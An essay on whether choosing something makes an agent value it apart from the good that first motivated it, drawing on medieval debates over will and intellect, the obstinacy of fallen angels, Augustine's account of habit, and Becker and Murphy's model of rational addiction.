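# Can a Choice Sustain Itself? Whether Agents Come to Value What They Have Chosen Regardless of Why They Chose It

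## The question and the two classic positions on will and intellect

People usually choose a thing for some good they see in it, as when they choose a meal for its taste or a job for its pay. Sometimes they go on valuing the thing after that good has gone. Theologians, philosophers, economists and psychologists have argued over whether the choosing itself can sustain such a preference. A choice is *self-reinforcing* if it makes the chooser value the chosen thing more, and so makes the same choice more likely next time, without any new evidence that the thing is good.

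Suppose a woman starts running at forty for the sake of her heart. Health is the *original good*, the feature for which she first chose to run. Ten years later a cardiologist tells her that running does her heart no good. She believes him, but she keeps running and would be sorry to stop. She may have come to enjoy the people she runs with, in which case she values running for something else. She may have grown fond of running through choosing it so often. Or she may now think of herself as a runner and treat that as a reason to run. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought something like this happens often. In a passage quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness, desire and will*, he says that when a purpose is habitual, people desire the thing because they will it, rather than the other way round.

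It is easy to run three different claims together here:

1. Choosing a thing causes the chooser to like it more.
2. Choosing a thing makes it good for the chooser, or gives the chooser a reason to stick with it.
3. A preference can persist with no good to support it.

The claim about liking is causal, and an experimenter can test it by measuring how much people like a thing before and after they choose it. Such measurements could not establish the claim about reasons, since the runner might grow fonder of running every year and still have no more reason to run than she had at the start. The claim about persistence does not follow from either of the others. The extra liking might wear off within a week. And if choosing running made it good for her, that good would support her preference, so her case would no longer show a preference persisting without a good to support it.

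### The will as a power of its own

Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from theologians of the late thirteenth century. Earlier writers had a notion of willing as an act of desire, but according to *Intellectualism and voluntarism* (2009), a chapter of *The Cambridge History of Medieval Philosophy*, they lacked the idea of the will as a power of the soul distinct from both the intellect and the sense appetite.

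The sense appetite is the capacity to desire what the senses present as good. The will, on the definition that Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) made standard, is a *rational* appetite, the capacity to desire what one understands to be good. The two can conflict. Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, give the example of a person with gluten intolerance who craves a beer but has a rational desire to avoid it. They also caution that, although medieval authors write that the intellect judges and the will chooses, strictly speaking the person does both by means of these powers.

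Once theologians had separated will from intellect, they could disagree about which of the two makes a decision free. The abstract of *Intellectualism and Voluntarism* dates a clear divide to the early 1270s, when that question became central. Nearly everyone in the dispute agreed that human beings are free, but they disagreed about what that freedom rests on. Church authorities condemned philosophical propositions once in 1270 and twice in 1277, and some of these propositions expressed intellectualist views (Hoffmann 2020, *Voluntarism and the Condemnation of Intellectualism*). The Bishop of Paris alone condemned 219 propositions in 1277, most of them from Aristotle and his commentators, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*. Many later theologians concluded from the condemnations that they had to show that the will itself is free.

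### Intellectualism

*Intellectualism* is the view that choice follows the intellect's judgement of what is good, so a preference lasts only if the judgement does. Aquinas is the usual example, but Godfrey of Fontaines, a theologian active in the 1280s, held a stricter version. On Godfrey's account, deliberation ends in an all-things-considered judgement about what to choose. The object, as the person judges it, then causes the will to choose it, and the person cannot choose anything else while the judgement stands.

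The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Godfrey of Fontaines* gives one of his arguments for this. Suppose a patient wants to be healthy and concludes that applying an ointment is the way to become so. If she could refuse the ointment while still holding that conclusion, she would both will her health, because she desires it, and not will it, because she rejects what she takes to be the means to it. She can change her mind, but only by deliberating further and reaching a new judgement.

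Much depends on the words "all things considered". Most people have more than one end, so a patient who refuses the ointment because it stinks is hardly contradicting herself. Godfrey would presumably reply that her final judgement was then against the ointment. That reply is consistent, but it makes it hard to see how anyone could ever detect a person choosing against a final judgement.

Godfrey's opponents worried instead that if choice depends on judgement, and people cannot help how things strike them, then they do not control their choices. Godfrey answered that they do control their deliberation, because they can dwell on some considerations and push others away. The runner can think about the cold clear mornings and not about the cardiologist, and a judgement she maintains in this way will go on producing the same choice. Intellectualism is therefore compatible with stubborn preferences,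 provided that some judgement, however she came by it, is still in place.

### Psychological voluntarism

*Psychological voluntarism* is the view that the intellect's judgement of what is best need not determine what a person's will chooses. Its most influential early defender was Henry of Ghent, Godfrey's rival. In a disputed question translated into English as *Henry of Ghent on the Primacy of the Will*, Henry grants that the intellect directs the will, but only as a servant directs his master by carrying a light ahead of him at night so that the master does not stumble. The master decides where to go and can send the servant away.

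The image rests on an argument that Hoffmann places at the core of Henry's theory. The intellect does not control its own act. For example, nobody can simply decide to find a good proof unconvincing. So whatever control people have over their acts must come from the will, and a will with such control can choose even against the judgement of what is best. Henry still considers reason necessary, since nobody can want what they have no thought of, but only as a *causa sine qua non*, a condition without which the will cannot act. In *Martin Pickavé on Henry of Ghent and Freedom*, an interview for History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps, the historian explains this with a hot stove. The stove cannot heat anything unless something, such as a pot of water, is on it, but the water does not make the stove hot.

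Godfrey thought the theory impossible because it has the will move itself, and he held that nothing can bring itself from potentiality to actuality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry of Ghent* reports Henry's reply that this principle governs material things and does not apply in the same way to spiritual powers. How much weight one gives this exchange depends on how far one is willing to apply Aristotelian physics to psychology. Henry's argument about control assumes less, but it is weak where Godfrey attacked it, because people do seem to have some control over what they attend to when they deliberate. Henry would say that this control is already an act of the will.

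John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan (c. 1266–1308), defended the will's freedom more moderately. According to the Gifford Lectures' *The Primacy of the Will*, Scotus takes a free will to be one that could have done the opposite in the same circumstances. Nobody thinks the intellect is free in this sense, so a will that had to follow the intellect's judgement would not be free either. For Scotus, that judgement inclines the will, but the will can always resist it.

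Scotus also compared the will's effect on thought to visual attention. Without moving their eyes, people can attend to something away from the centre of their visual field and so see it more distinctly. Similarly, a person may take pleasure in an idea at the edge of her thoughts, and the pleasure makes the idea stand out, so she looks at it more closely. Only one more step is needed for a choice to reinforce itself. If the closer look makes the thing's attractions more vivid, she will take more pleasure in it and look again.

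### Where the two sides part, and who belongs to which

Hoffmann and Michon state the disagreement with two conditionals. Let *J* stand for "she finally judges that she should run" and *C* for "she chooses to run". Intellectualists accept both:

- *C → J*: she chooses to run only if she judges that she should.
- *J → C*: if she judges that she should run, she chooses to.

The disagreement is mainly about *J → C*. Henry and Scotus deny it. Another kind of voluntarist, such as Peter Auriol, can accept it but adds that the will helped produce the final judgement, in a way that no earlier judgement fully explains. Hoffmann and Michon write that voluntarists also accept *C → J*, in the sense that choice presupposes some rational consideration. This qualification is needed because someone who chooses to stay in bed against her final judgement has seen something good about staying in bed but has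 not finally judged that she should.

Historians disagree about how to classify Aquinas and Scotus. Henry read Aquinas as holding that judgement determines choice, and some present-day scholars think that reading is well grounded. Others read him as an intellectualist who leaves judgement undetermined, or as a voluntarist. Hoffmann and Michon argue that for Aquinas practical reasoning never forces its conclusion, because a person can always revise a premise or add one. Bowlin thinks that Aquinas used intellectualist and voluntarist elements for different purposes and never combined them, and that interpreters should not try to do so. Readings of Scotus vary just as widely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats him as the representative voluntarist and notes a dispute over whether he later moved closer to Henry, while the Gifford Lectures call his position "hardly voluntarism at all".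 Godfrey and Henry are clearer examples of the two positions, so the contrast is best drawn from them.

### Choosing under the appearance of good

Both camps accept that people choose only what appears good to them in some way. Aquinas gives the reasoning in *The Objects of the Will*, a question of his *Summa theologiae*. Every appetite is an inclination, and things incline only toward what suits them. The will inclines toward what a person has apprehended, and people can apprehend wrongly, so a person can will something that isn't good as long as she apprehends it as good. An alcoholic who thinks heavy drinking is good and abstinence is bad fits this principle.

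In the same text, Aquinas also says that people will a means only because it leads to an end, so what they really will in the means is the end. If the runner runs as a means to health and then learns that running does nothing for her health, there should be nothing left in running for her to will.

This is why self-reinforcing choice is puzzling. The fact that she chose running yesterday is not a feature of running, and it is not evidence that running is good, unless she has forgotten her reasons and trusts her earlier self to have had some. Yet a self-reinforcing choice is supposed to make her value running more. Someone who keeps the principle has to find some apparent good that would explain this. Perhaps the runner does not quite believe the cardiologist. Perhaps running now looks good to her for its own sake, as virtue does for Mill. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility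 Is Susceptible*, he allows that actions may count as virtuous only because they promote some further end, but still maintains that virtue is to be desired for itself. Or perhaps the choice has changed how running looks to her. Even Godfrey can accept this, since he held that the way an end appears to people depends on their dispositions, so that a vice makes the ends that go with it seem worth pursuing.

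The puzzle remains under voluntarism. For Scotus, the will can turn away from what the intellect presents, but only toward something else that is good in some respect. Pickavé reaches the same conclusion about Henry, since a will that cannot act without a reason seems to need another reason to go against the first. His interviewer, Peter Adamson, points out that an intellectualist could then say the person found the other reason more compelling.

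The principle risks being empty. If anything a person chooses automatically counts as having looked good to her, then no behaviour could conflict with the principle. It has content only where there is some way to tell what looked good to her independently of what she chose.

### A stronger voluntarism

So far voluntarism has been a psychological view about what produces a choice. *Value-conferring voluntarism* is the stronger view that an act of will can make a thing good, or make a consideration a reason, for the one who wills it. Henry held the psychological view but not this one. He thought that the will seeks a good thing because that thing has some share in the first goodness, which is God's, and that no human choice gives the thing that share.

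Scotus's position is more complicated because he thought that some of what people ought to do depends on God's will. In his view, God could have issued different commandments about how people should treat one another, but could not have commanded people to hate him. According to the Gifford Lectures, Scotus held that the obligation to love God rests on how lovable God is, and that loving God has its value before any act of the divine will. The Irish churchman William King later made a bolder claim about creatures, that an act of free choice can make its own object pleasing to the chooser.

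The two voluntarisms have different implications for the runner. If only the psychological view is true, she can go on choosing to run against her own better judgement, and that judgement may still be right. If the value-conferring view is true, her commitment may have made running worthwhile for her, in which case her judgement is wrong.

### Four questions for any case

Cases like the runner's differ a great deal in their details, and four questions help to tell them apart.

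1. *What does the choice change?* It might change how much the agent likes the thing, what she notices about it, what she believes about it, or what reasons she has. It might also change only her circumstances: after ten years the runner has good shoes and a Sunday group.

2. *Does the valuing survive the loss of the original good?* To find out, one needs a case in which the good has really gone, or was never there, and in which the agent knows it. A runner who secretly doubts her cardiologist proves nothing.

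3. *Has some other good taken its place?* If she now runs for the company, her preference has changed its support, and it should fade when the group breaks up. If it does not fade then either, the case for self-reinforcement gets stronger, though there may be a further good that nobody has thought to look for.

4. *Do the agent's values settle or drift?* Repeated choice might fix a preference in place, for better or worse; medieval theologians believed that the demons had fixed themselves in evil by a single choice. It might instead carry the agent, a little at a time, toward values she never aimed at and that no new evidence about the goods explains. That gradual change is *value drift*, and someone undergoing it may find each separate step entirely reasonable.

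## The fallen angels: a choice that is never taken back

The demons are the extreme case of values that become fixed. Medieval theologians took the story of the angels' fall mostly from the *Sentences*, a twelfth-century compilation by Peter Lombard that became the standard textbook of theology. In Lombard's version, God created all the angels good, and they stayed good for a short while before making their first free choice. Some turned to God and could never sin afterwards. The others followed Lucifer, the highest angel, who wanted to be God's equal, and they permanently lost the ability to will what is good. Theologians called this condition *obstinacy*.

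Readers can follow the argument about fallen angels without believing in angels. In *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, Hoffmann separates the question of whether angels fell, which theologians answered from revelation, from the question of whether such a fall is possible, which anyone can investigate by reasoning. He compares the medieval discussions to the thought experiments of present-day philosophers. When a person makes a bad choice and never reverses it, there are usually too many possible explanations, such as anger, a bad upbringing or ignorance of the facts. The theologians assumed that an angel has no body and therefore no passions, which are bodily emotions such as anger and lust. They also assumed that before its first sin it had no bad habits or ordinary ignorance. Only its intellect and will could then explain its choice.

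Aristotle had attributed lasting wickedness to repeated bad acts, which produce a vice that makes people prone to act badly again. The theologians had to explain how a single act could have an even stronger effect.

Lucifer's sin still fits the principle that agents choose only what appears good to them in some way. Hoffmann remarks in the Catholic University of America's *What Can Angels Teach Us About Free Will* that even Lucifer wants something good from doing evil, namely to be equal to God and superior to others. This is the original good in his case, and the theologians had to explain why he never stops wanting it.

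### Aquinas: a judgement that cannot be revised

Aquinas returned to the problem several times. By the dates in Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel*, he treated it in *De veritate* around 1258, in the first part of the *Summa theologiae* between about 1265 and 1268, and in *De malo* around 1270. The best-known version is the article of the *Summa* called *Whether the will of the demons is obstinate in evil?* The argument goes like this:

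1. An appetite matches the kind of knowledge that moves it.
2. Human beings know by reasoning. They pass from one consideration to another, and the way stays open to either of two opposite conclusions.
3. Angels do not reason. They grasp a thing at once and unchangeably, as people grasp a first principle.
4. So a human will holds on to what it has chosen in a way that allows it to let go, and an angel's will does not let go.

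Aquinas sums this up with a common saying of his time, that human free will is flexible both before and after a choice, while an angel's is flexible only before it.

One first principle is that a whole is greater than its part. Nobody reaches this by weighing evidence, and nobody expects to learn something that will overturn it. Feser (2023), in *Aquinas on the Fixity of the Will After Death*, defends the argument by pointing out that people correct their choices by going back over the reasoning that led to them. Angels don't reason their way to a choice, so they have nothing to go back over.

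In *De veritate*, Aquinas reaches a similar conclusion by asking how people get out of their bad choices. Passion leads some people astray, but it dies down, and someone whose idea of what to aim for was sound all along can then correct herself. Habit misleads others, but it never corrupts the whole person. A lustful man may still feel the urge to attempt something hard, and the effort will make him less soft. False judgement is curable too, because people reach their judgements by inquiry and comparison, so contrary arguments can change them. None of these remedies works for an angel. It has no passions, and its only appetite is the will, so no other appetite can oppose its choice. It also cannot put aside a judgement it has accepted, "whether it be true or false".

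That last phrase is a problem for the comparison with first principles. People cannot give up the belief that a whole is greater than its part, surely in part because they see that it is true. Lucifer's judgement was false, so he cannot have seen that it was true. Aquinas must therefore mean that the way an angel accepts a judgement is enough to make it irreversible. The example of the whole and its part gives little support to this much stronger claim.

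Aquinas also explains, in a passage of *De malo* that Feser quotes, why the angels' will was ever flexible if they grasp everything unchangeably. From the beginning, he says, angels know everything they can know by nature, and their will about all of that never changes. But they could still choose whether to turn toward a happiness beyond their nature, the direct vision of God. Because a being receives everything in the manner of its nature, angels hold to their choice for or against God as irrevocably as they hold to everything else.

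This answer explains how there could be one free choice better than it explains why there could be only one. A woman who has no doubts about the multiplication table may still change her mind about tomorrow's weather, so being unable to revise one kind of belief doesn't obviously make someone unable to revise another. Feser would presumably say that she changes her mind because she hears a forecast and draws an inference, whereas angels have no sense organs and draw no inferences, but the demons do seem to have learned something since their fall.

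### The devil who has given up hope

In the third objection of the *Summa* article, Aquinas has an objector argue that if the demons were obstinate in anything, it would be in the pride by which they fell. But the motive for that pride was excellence, which is no longer there, so the pride must be gone too. The objector assumes that an agent's preference ends when the good that first motivated it is gone.

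Aquinas replies that the devil's first sin remains in him as a desire, although he no longer believes he can get what he desired. He compares the devil to a man who wills to commit a murder, believing he can, and then loses the power to do it. That man may still wish he had done it, and would do it now if he could.

The reply is convincing, but it gives only limited support to the idea that choices reinforce themselves. The devil has lost the prospect of excellence, but he still thinks that excellence of that kind would be good to have. He is like a runner whose knees have given out but who still longs to run, whereas the runner in the earlier example has learned that running does nothing for her heart. Desire can evidently persist without hope. To show that it can also persist once its object no longer seems good, one would need a devil who saw nothing attractive in being God's equal and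 wanted it anyway. Aquinas doesn't allow for such a devil. In *De veritate* he says that every sin involves choosing an apparent good, and that the choosing would stop if the appearance of good vanished.

The reply also shows that demons can learn unwelcome truths. Elsewhere in the article, Aquinas says that they acknowledge truths about God unwillingly, because the evidence compels them. So the claim that nothing can unsettle a demon's judgement must be about its judgement of its ultimate end. Feser gives the best reason for thinking that this judgement is special, which is that an ultimate end has the same role in deciding what to do as first principles have in reasoning. Someone who makes a mistake in reasoning can correct it by going back to first principles, but someone who is wrong about the first principles has nothing more basic to go back to. A demon with the wrong ultimate end may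 learn any number of facts and use them all to pursue that end.

### Is the demon held by its choice or by its judgement?

One way to find out is to keep the choice the same and vary the manner of knowing. Aquinas does almost this in his account of human beings. According to Feser, he thinks that a single mortal sin, one grave enough to break a person's friendship with God, already gives her life the wrong goal. Yet she can repent as long as she lives. After death, Aquinas says in *De veritate*, the soul no longer receives anything from the senses and no longer has the competing appetites that depend on the body. It then knows and desires as an angel does, and can no longer turn back. She has made no further choice in the meantime, so the choice alone can't make her state permanent. It is permanent because of her judgement and because she has no desire that would make her question it.

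The demon is therefore a good intellectualist case, since its preference lasts because its judgement lasts. The choice still matters because it decides which judgement the angel keeps. Hoffmann argues in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism* that, for Aquinas, nothing determined the angels' choice in advance. They all acted for reasons, but nothing fully explains why some acted for a good reason and others for a bad one.

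Aquinas comes closer to self-reinforcement in his replies to objections in *De veritate*, where he says that a will becomes in some sense one with what it loves. At first it could have chosen either way, but once it has given itself to sin, sin becomes almost natural to it, and it will not return to its original disposition unless something causes it to. Here choosing does seem to change the chooser so that what she chose suits her. But living people also give themselves to sin, and Aquinas thinks they can turn back from it. So even if this attachment helps to keep a will fixed on its choice, he can't consistently regard it as enough on its own.

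In the same article, Aquinas adds to his psychological explanation that divine justice is the first and principal cause of obstinacy, since no sinner turns back without grace, God's help, and God does not give it to the demons. Readers differ over how well his successive treatments fit together. Feser sees differences of detail and emphasis, and he notes that Hoffmann and Joseph Dowd have suggested that the treatments contain importantly different arguments.

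### What could hold a will that need not follow judgement?

A voluntarist can't use Aquinas's main argument, because if the will can go against the intellect's judgement, an unchanging judgement won't keep the will fixed. *Necessary (and Free?) Obstinacy* (Hoffmann, 2020) surveys the explanations that theologians from Aquinas to Ockham proposed. They all start from God's refusal of grace, and the table lists what each theologian added to it.

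| Theologian | What keeps the demons in evil | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Aquinas | A fixed way of knowing | The nature of angels |
| Henry of Ghent | The forcefulness of their will | The demons themselves |
| Peter John Olivi | A bond that ties their will to evil | God |
| John Duns Scotus | Immoderate self-love | God |
| Peter Auriol | A habit of wickedness | God |
| William of Ockham | Hatred of God | God |
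| Durand of St. Pourçain | No psychological cause | God's decree |

God appears surprisingly often in the last column. Auriol's explanation involves a habit, as Aristotle's does, but his demons acquire the habit from God rather than by practice.

Henry is the exception among the voluntarists because he places the cause of the choice's permanence in the will itself. This makes his demons the best medieval candidates for a choice that sustains itself. But his explanation fits poorly with the rest of his theory. Henry compared the will to a master who can send away the servant carrying his lamp. If the master strides off in the wrong direction, the force of his stride is his own, and it is hard to see why he couldn't turn round. Henry might answer that an angel puts its whole will into its choice and has none left to reverse it. That would explain the permanence, but it would also mean that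 the will controls its first act and then loses control to it, which is odd for someone who based freedom on the will's control over its own acts.

Olivi, a Franciscan of the generation before Scotus, thought that the ability to sin is an essential part of a creature's freedom. On that view, it is hard to explain how a will could become fixed in evil without an outside force, and Olivi holds that God binds the demons' will to evil. If so, their persistence is no evidence that a choice can sustain itself.

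Scotus gave more than one answer. In two of his commentaries on Lombard, the *Lectura* and the *Ordinatio*, God merely withholds grace from the demons, and without it none of their acts can be fully good. In the *Reportatio parisiensis*, a record of his teaching in Paris, the demons can perform single acts that are good in themselves. These acts never have any worth, however, because the will that produces them is permanently disordered, and the disorder depends on God's will. Hoffmann's summary, in which God causes the demons' immoderate self-love, seems closer to the Paris version.

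Pini (2012), in *Scotus on Hell*, finds a similar idea in what Scotus says about damned human beings. Their repenting would involve no contradiction, but they cannot repent because one of the rules by which God governs the world is that whatever a person willed last stays willed for ever. Scotus does not justify this rule. Pini suggests that God may have preferred a world in which this life is the only test of a moral agent.

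*The Angelic Will*, a chapter from a handbook of Thomist thought, credits Scotus with the view that the demons committed many mortal sins before they became obstinate and could have repented after each one, until God decreed otherwise. If this is right, there was no single fateful choice. The chapter sides with Aquinas against Scotus, so its summary calls for some caution. But the view fits Scotus's definition of a free will as one that can always do the opposite in the same circumstances. On that definition, no past choice, however wicked, could take away the ability to choose differently.

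So a voluntarist who wants the demons' choice to be permanent without God's help has two options. One is to say, with Henry, that the will overpowers itself. The other is to say that the demons could turn back at any moment but never do. This second option is coherent, but it doesn't explain why they never turn back, and it gives up the claim that they are *unable* to repent.

### Suárez: weakness left to itself

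Francisco Suárez, a Spanish Jesuit who wrote about three centuries after Scotus, tried to keep both kinds of explanation. In *Obstinacy in Suárez's Demonology*, Braekman (2023) finds that he follows Aquinas's *De malo*, which combined an internal cause with God's refusal of grace. For Suárez, obstinacy is a punishment. The demons broke an eternal law, and their punishment lasts as long as the stain of that offence, which stays with them. But God does not have to push them into further evil. They cannot turn away from evil because their condition is miserable and a created will is naturally frail when it has only its own strength to rely on.

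Suárez contrasts the demons with the good angels, who cannot turn away from God because what they see is too good not to love. The demons remain in evil through a kind of collapse, not because any comparable good attracts them to it.

Suárez also distinguishes two forms of obstinacy. The demons delight in the sin they have already committed, so they cannot repent of it. They also cannot do anything good in the future, although they can still choose between evils. A demon might do something that looks right from outside, but for Suárez an act is morally good only if the agent does it because it is right, and demons do everything out of self-love. He calls their inability to act well a moral impossibility, meaning that they never do a good act.

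Suárez's charge that Scotus contradicted himself by calling the demons both free to do good and incapable of it seems unfair. A swimmer with her hands tied is able to swim in one sense and unable in another, and Scotus can say that the demons keep the natural power to will well but lack the grace that would make their acts good. Suárez has a harder problem. Frailty explains why the demons would often fail, but frail people sometimes act well. To explain why the demons always fail, he needs the punishment, and with it God's decision to leave them as they are.

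Hartman makes a related point about humans in hell. Some philosophers of religion hold that these people have freely developed vices that make repentance psychologically impossible, even though God still wants them back. Hartman replies that God could, and would, change their characters enough to give them new motives. Even a very stubborn disposition is permanent only if nobody who can change it ever does.

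### Could a demon learn its way out?

The demons are miserable, so they have every reason to look for a way out. *Do Demons Continue to Sin?* (Costa, 2020) describes the paradox that theologians of the period reached, in which the damned freely cause, wholly or in part, the act that is their punishment and that they would like to escape. "Freely" is less strange here than it sounds because, according to Hoffmann, medieval thinkers generally recognised a broad sense of freedom in which an act is free if it comes from the agent's own intellect and will, even if the agent could not have done otherwise. The description is harder to apply to Ockham's demons, whose hatred comes from God.

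Whether the fallen angels could learn from their misery and repent depends on what keeps them in their choice. If God binds their will, as Olivi thought, they might understand their situation perfectly and still not repent. The same is true of Scotus's demons after God's decree. Before the decree, according to *The Angelic Will*, they could have repented whether or not they had learned anything, because their will could change without a better judgement.

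On Henry's account, the will can act against the intellect, so an angel might come to see that it had chosen badly and still be carried along by the force of its first choice. Its preference would then have survived the loss of its original good, with the angel's full knowledge. But this depends on the idea that a will can overpower itself, which is hard to accept given Henry's own theory of control.

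Aquinas draws the opposite conclusion about anyone who learns and reasons as human beings do. In *De veritate* he grants that a living person can be obstinate, but only imperfectly. Her will may have hardened so far that she feels only weak movements toward the good. He thinks even these are enough for her to begin turning back, because her passions will subside, her habits have not corrupted all of her, and some argument could always change her mind.

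## Habit and addiction: repeated choices that become hard to stop

Aquinas thought that habit can hold a living person to a bad choice, but never irrevocably. Augustine (354–430) gives the most famous description of this condition in Book VIII of his *Confessions*, writing about himself. He had come to believe that he should give up sex and worldly ambition and live for God, but he kept putting it off.

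### Augustine's chain

Augustine had just heard about Victorinus, who gave up teaching oratory rather than his faith when the emperor Julian forbade Christians to teach it. He longed to follow this example and could not. Nobody else was holding him back, he writes. His own will had become a chain, and he lists its links:

1. A perverse will produces lust.
2. Lust, if he indulges it, produces habit.
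3. Habit, if he does not resist it, becomes necessity.

In the first link of Augustine's chain, a perverse will produces lust, so willing comes before wanting. By a perverse will he means one that has turned from God toward lesser goods, and by lust he means more than sexual desire. This reverses the order one might expect, in which a person first feels a desire and then consents to it. Mill also thought that people can come to desire a thing because they will it.

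The second link is repetition. In *The Development of the Idea of Habit*, Prendiville (2016) finds that Augustine's word for habit, *consuetudo*, nearly always means a bad habit in the works he examines. Augustine also knew the ancient commonplace that habit is a second nature, a tendency that a person creates by acting and that then has predictable effects. Leibniz later appealed to custom too when arguing against William King.

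In the modern translation printed as *Augustine on the “Divided Will”*, habit, the third link in Augustine's chain, "hardens into compulsion" only if he fails to resist it, which implies that he could have resisted earlier. Even then the compulsion isn't absolute, because he breaks the habit in a garden after reading a verse of St Paul.

Aristotle had made the point about the early stages in *Nicomachean Ethics* III.5. The unjust man could once have avoided becoming unjust, so he is unjust voluntarily, even though he can't now stop being so just by wishing it. Aristotle compares him to someone who has thrown a stone and can't call it back, though it was up to him whether to throw it. Augustine applies the same reasoning to himself, and thinks his punishment is just because he had come willingly "whither I willed not".

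Aristotle's unjust man may not object to his own injustice, though, since a vice can make its ends look good to the person who has it. But Augustine sees what is wrong with his life. He used to excuse his delay by saying that he wasn't sure of the truth, and he admits that he no longer has this excuse. He compares himself to a man who knows it is time to get up and agrees that being awake is better, but stays in bed because drowsiness is pleasant.

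A new will has grown up in him and opposes the old one. He still wants his old pleasures and keeps acting on that desire, but he no longer thinks he should pursue them. "Valuing" something can therefore mean wanting it or thinking that one should pursue it, and a person can do the first without the second.

Augustine finds it strange that his mind can move his hand at once but meets resistance when it commands itself. His explanation is that he does not will the change with his whole self. He rejects the view of the Manichees, a religious movement to which he had once belonged, that a good nature and an evil nature are fighting inside him, and insists that he himself was on both sides. He argues that a man might waver between the circus, the theatre, a burglary and adultery, and nobody would conclude that he had four natures.

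Augustine says his old life still pleased him, so his preference for it had not lost its original good. He had come to rank that pleasure below something else. It is harder to tell what the habit added to the pleasure, but the garden scene in the *Confessions* offers a clue. He imagines his old habits plucking at his clothes and asking whether he really thinks he can live without them. Their question is about how much it will hurt to stop, and it gives him no new reason to think the life is good.

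### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) explain habits like this one without assuming a second will. They call people *rational* if their tastes do not change and they plan consistently to get as much utility as possible over time. They apply the theory well beyond drugs, to work, music, television, religion and jogging.

At any moment, on their account, a person's utility depends on three quantities:

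*u* = *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*)

Here *c* is how much of the addictive good she consumes now, *y* is everything else she consumes, and *S* is a stock that her past consumption of the good has built up. The stock wears off at a rate δ. The function *u* stays the same all her life, so a heavy smoker and someone who has never smoked may have the same underlying tastes and differ only in *S*.

Becker and Murphy assume that a larger stock makes a further unit of consumption worth more, an effect that later economists call *reinforcement*. They also assume that, if the good is harmful, a larger stock makes the person worse off at any given level of consumption, which is a form of *tolerance*. Both effects can occur together. For example, a new smoker's day might be worth 10 to her without a cigarette and 11 with one, but after some years only 4 without and 8 with. Her days are worse either way, but the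 cigarette now adds 4 instead of 1.

Reinforcement is not enough to make her smoke more. She plans ahead, so she counts the future harm of each cigarette as part of its price, and this full price also rises as the stock grows. Her consumption increases only if the value of another cigarette rises faster than its full price. When that is so, smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. Becker and Murphy call this *adjacent complementarity*, and they define a person as potentially addicted to a good exactly when it holds. In simplified notation the condition is:

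(σ + 2δ)*k* > *m*

Here *k* is how much an extra unit of stock raises the value of further consumption, *m* is how quickly the harm from extra stock mounts as the stock grows, and σ is the rate at which the consumer discounts the future. Impatient people therefore become addicted more easily, as do people for whom the effects of past consumption wear off quickly.

Smoking comes close to the definition of a self-reinforcing choice. Smoking today makes smoking tomorrow worth more to the smoker, even though she has learned nothing new in its favour. But her preference always has some good to support it. She may have started to impress her friends, and she now smokes because a day without cigarettes is miserable. An intellectualist would have no trouble explaining her preference, since each cigarette really does improve her day.

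### When a habit outlives its first attraction

A simplified illustration shows what has to be true for such a habit to continue after the original good has gone. The numbers are made up. Let the stock next period be what remains of the present stock plus what the person consumes:

next *S* = (1 − *d*)*S* + *c*

Let her consumption depend on the original attraction of the good, *a*, and on the stock:

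*c* = *a* + *bS*

Becker and Murphy derive a rule of this second kind from the person's plan, whereas the illustration assumes one. Suppose half of the stock wears off each period, so *d* = 0.5, and the attraction falls to zero when the stock is 10.

| Periods since the attraction vanished | Stock if *b* = 0.3 | Stock if *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 13.3 |

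With *b* = 0.3, she consumes 3 in the first period while 5 units of the stock wear off, so the stock shrinks to 8 and the habit eventually dies out. With *b* = 0.6, she consumes 6, which more than replaces the loss, so the habit grows. In general, the stock shrinks when *b* is less than *d* and grows when *b* is greater. In Becker and Murphy's own continuous-time model, a steady level of consumption is likewise unstable exactly when *b* exceeds δ.

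The habit that dies out fades gradually. An attraction of *a* = 2 would have kept its stock at exactly 10 and consumption at 5. Once the attraction is gone, consumption drops to 3, then 2.4, then 1.9. An observer who checked after one or two periods would see the person still consuming a fair amount and might conclude that the habit no longer depended on its original good, even though it was fading.

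Once the habit is growing, it can continue without whatever started it, even if she somewhat dislikes the good. At a stock of 10, it keeps growing unless *a* falls to −1 or lower. At a stock of 20, *a* would have to fall to −2. So the longer she waits, the more unpleasant the good has to become before she gives it up. But in this model, if *a* and the stock are both zero, the habit never starts.

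Becker and Murphy think that a temporary event often starts an addiction. They describe a soldier who takes heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. If he builds up a large enough stock of past use there, he will keep taking it at home, although he would have abstained had he never been sent. They concede that most addicted veterans gave up drugs after returning to the United States, while many did not and others became dependent on alcohol instead. For most of these men, the drug habit apparently did not sustain itself.

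In Becker and Murphy's model, adjacent complementarity can weaken as the stock gets large, so consumption levels off at a high rate. Between that rate and abstention is an unstable point from which people move towards one or the other, so few should go on consuming a little. Becker and Murphy cite cigarettes and cocaine as goods that people tend to use either heavily or hardly at all. Where a person's consumption settles can depend on a small difference at the start. Later economists have added random shocks to the stock, and *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (2026) notes that this produces relapses and cycles of abstinence and bingeing.

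### The addict who says she wants to stop

Many addicts say, as Augustine did, that they want to stop and can't. Becker and Murphy see no difference between this and single people saying they want to marry but can't. On their account, both groups mean that they will change once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term drawbacks. An addict may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and fail each time without being irrational, because she doesn't know in advance which method will make stopping bearable.

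The theory also explains why strong addictions end abruptly. If consumption now and consumption later strongly reinforce each other, somebody who plans to smoke very little next month has little reason to smoke much today. She will quit all at once, accepting a large loss now for a larger gain later. Becker and Murphy argue that a person need not be weak-willed to quit "cold turkey" in this way.

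Becker and Murphy contrast their view with theories in which different personalities compete for control of one person. In these theories, the personality that wants to be sober joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the one that wants to drink. Augustine takes a third view. He says he is one person, but denies that he is following a single consistent plan.

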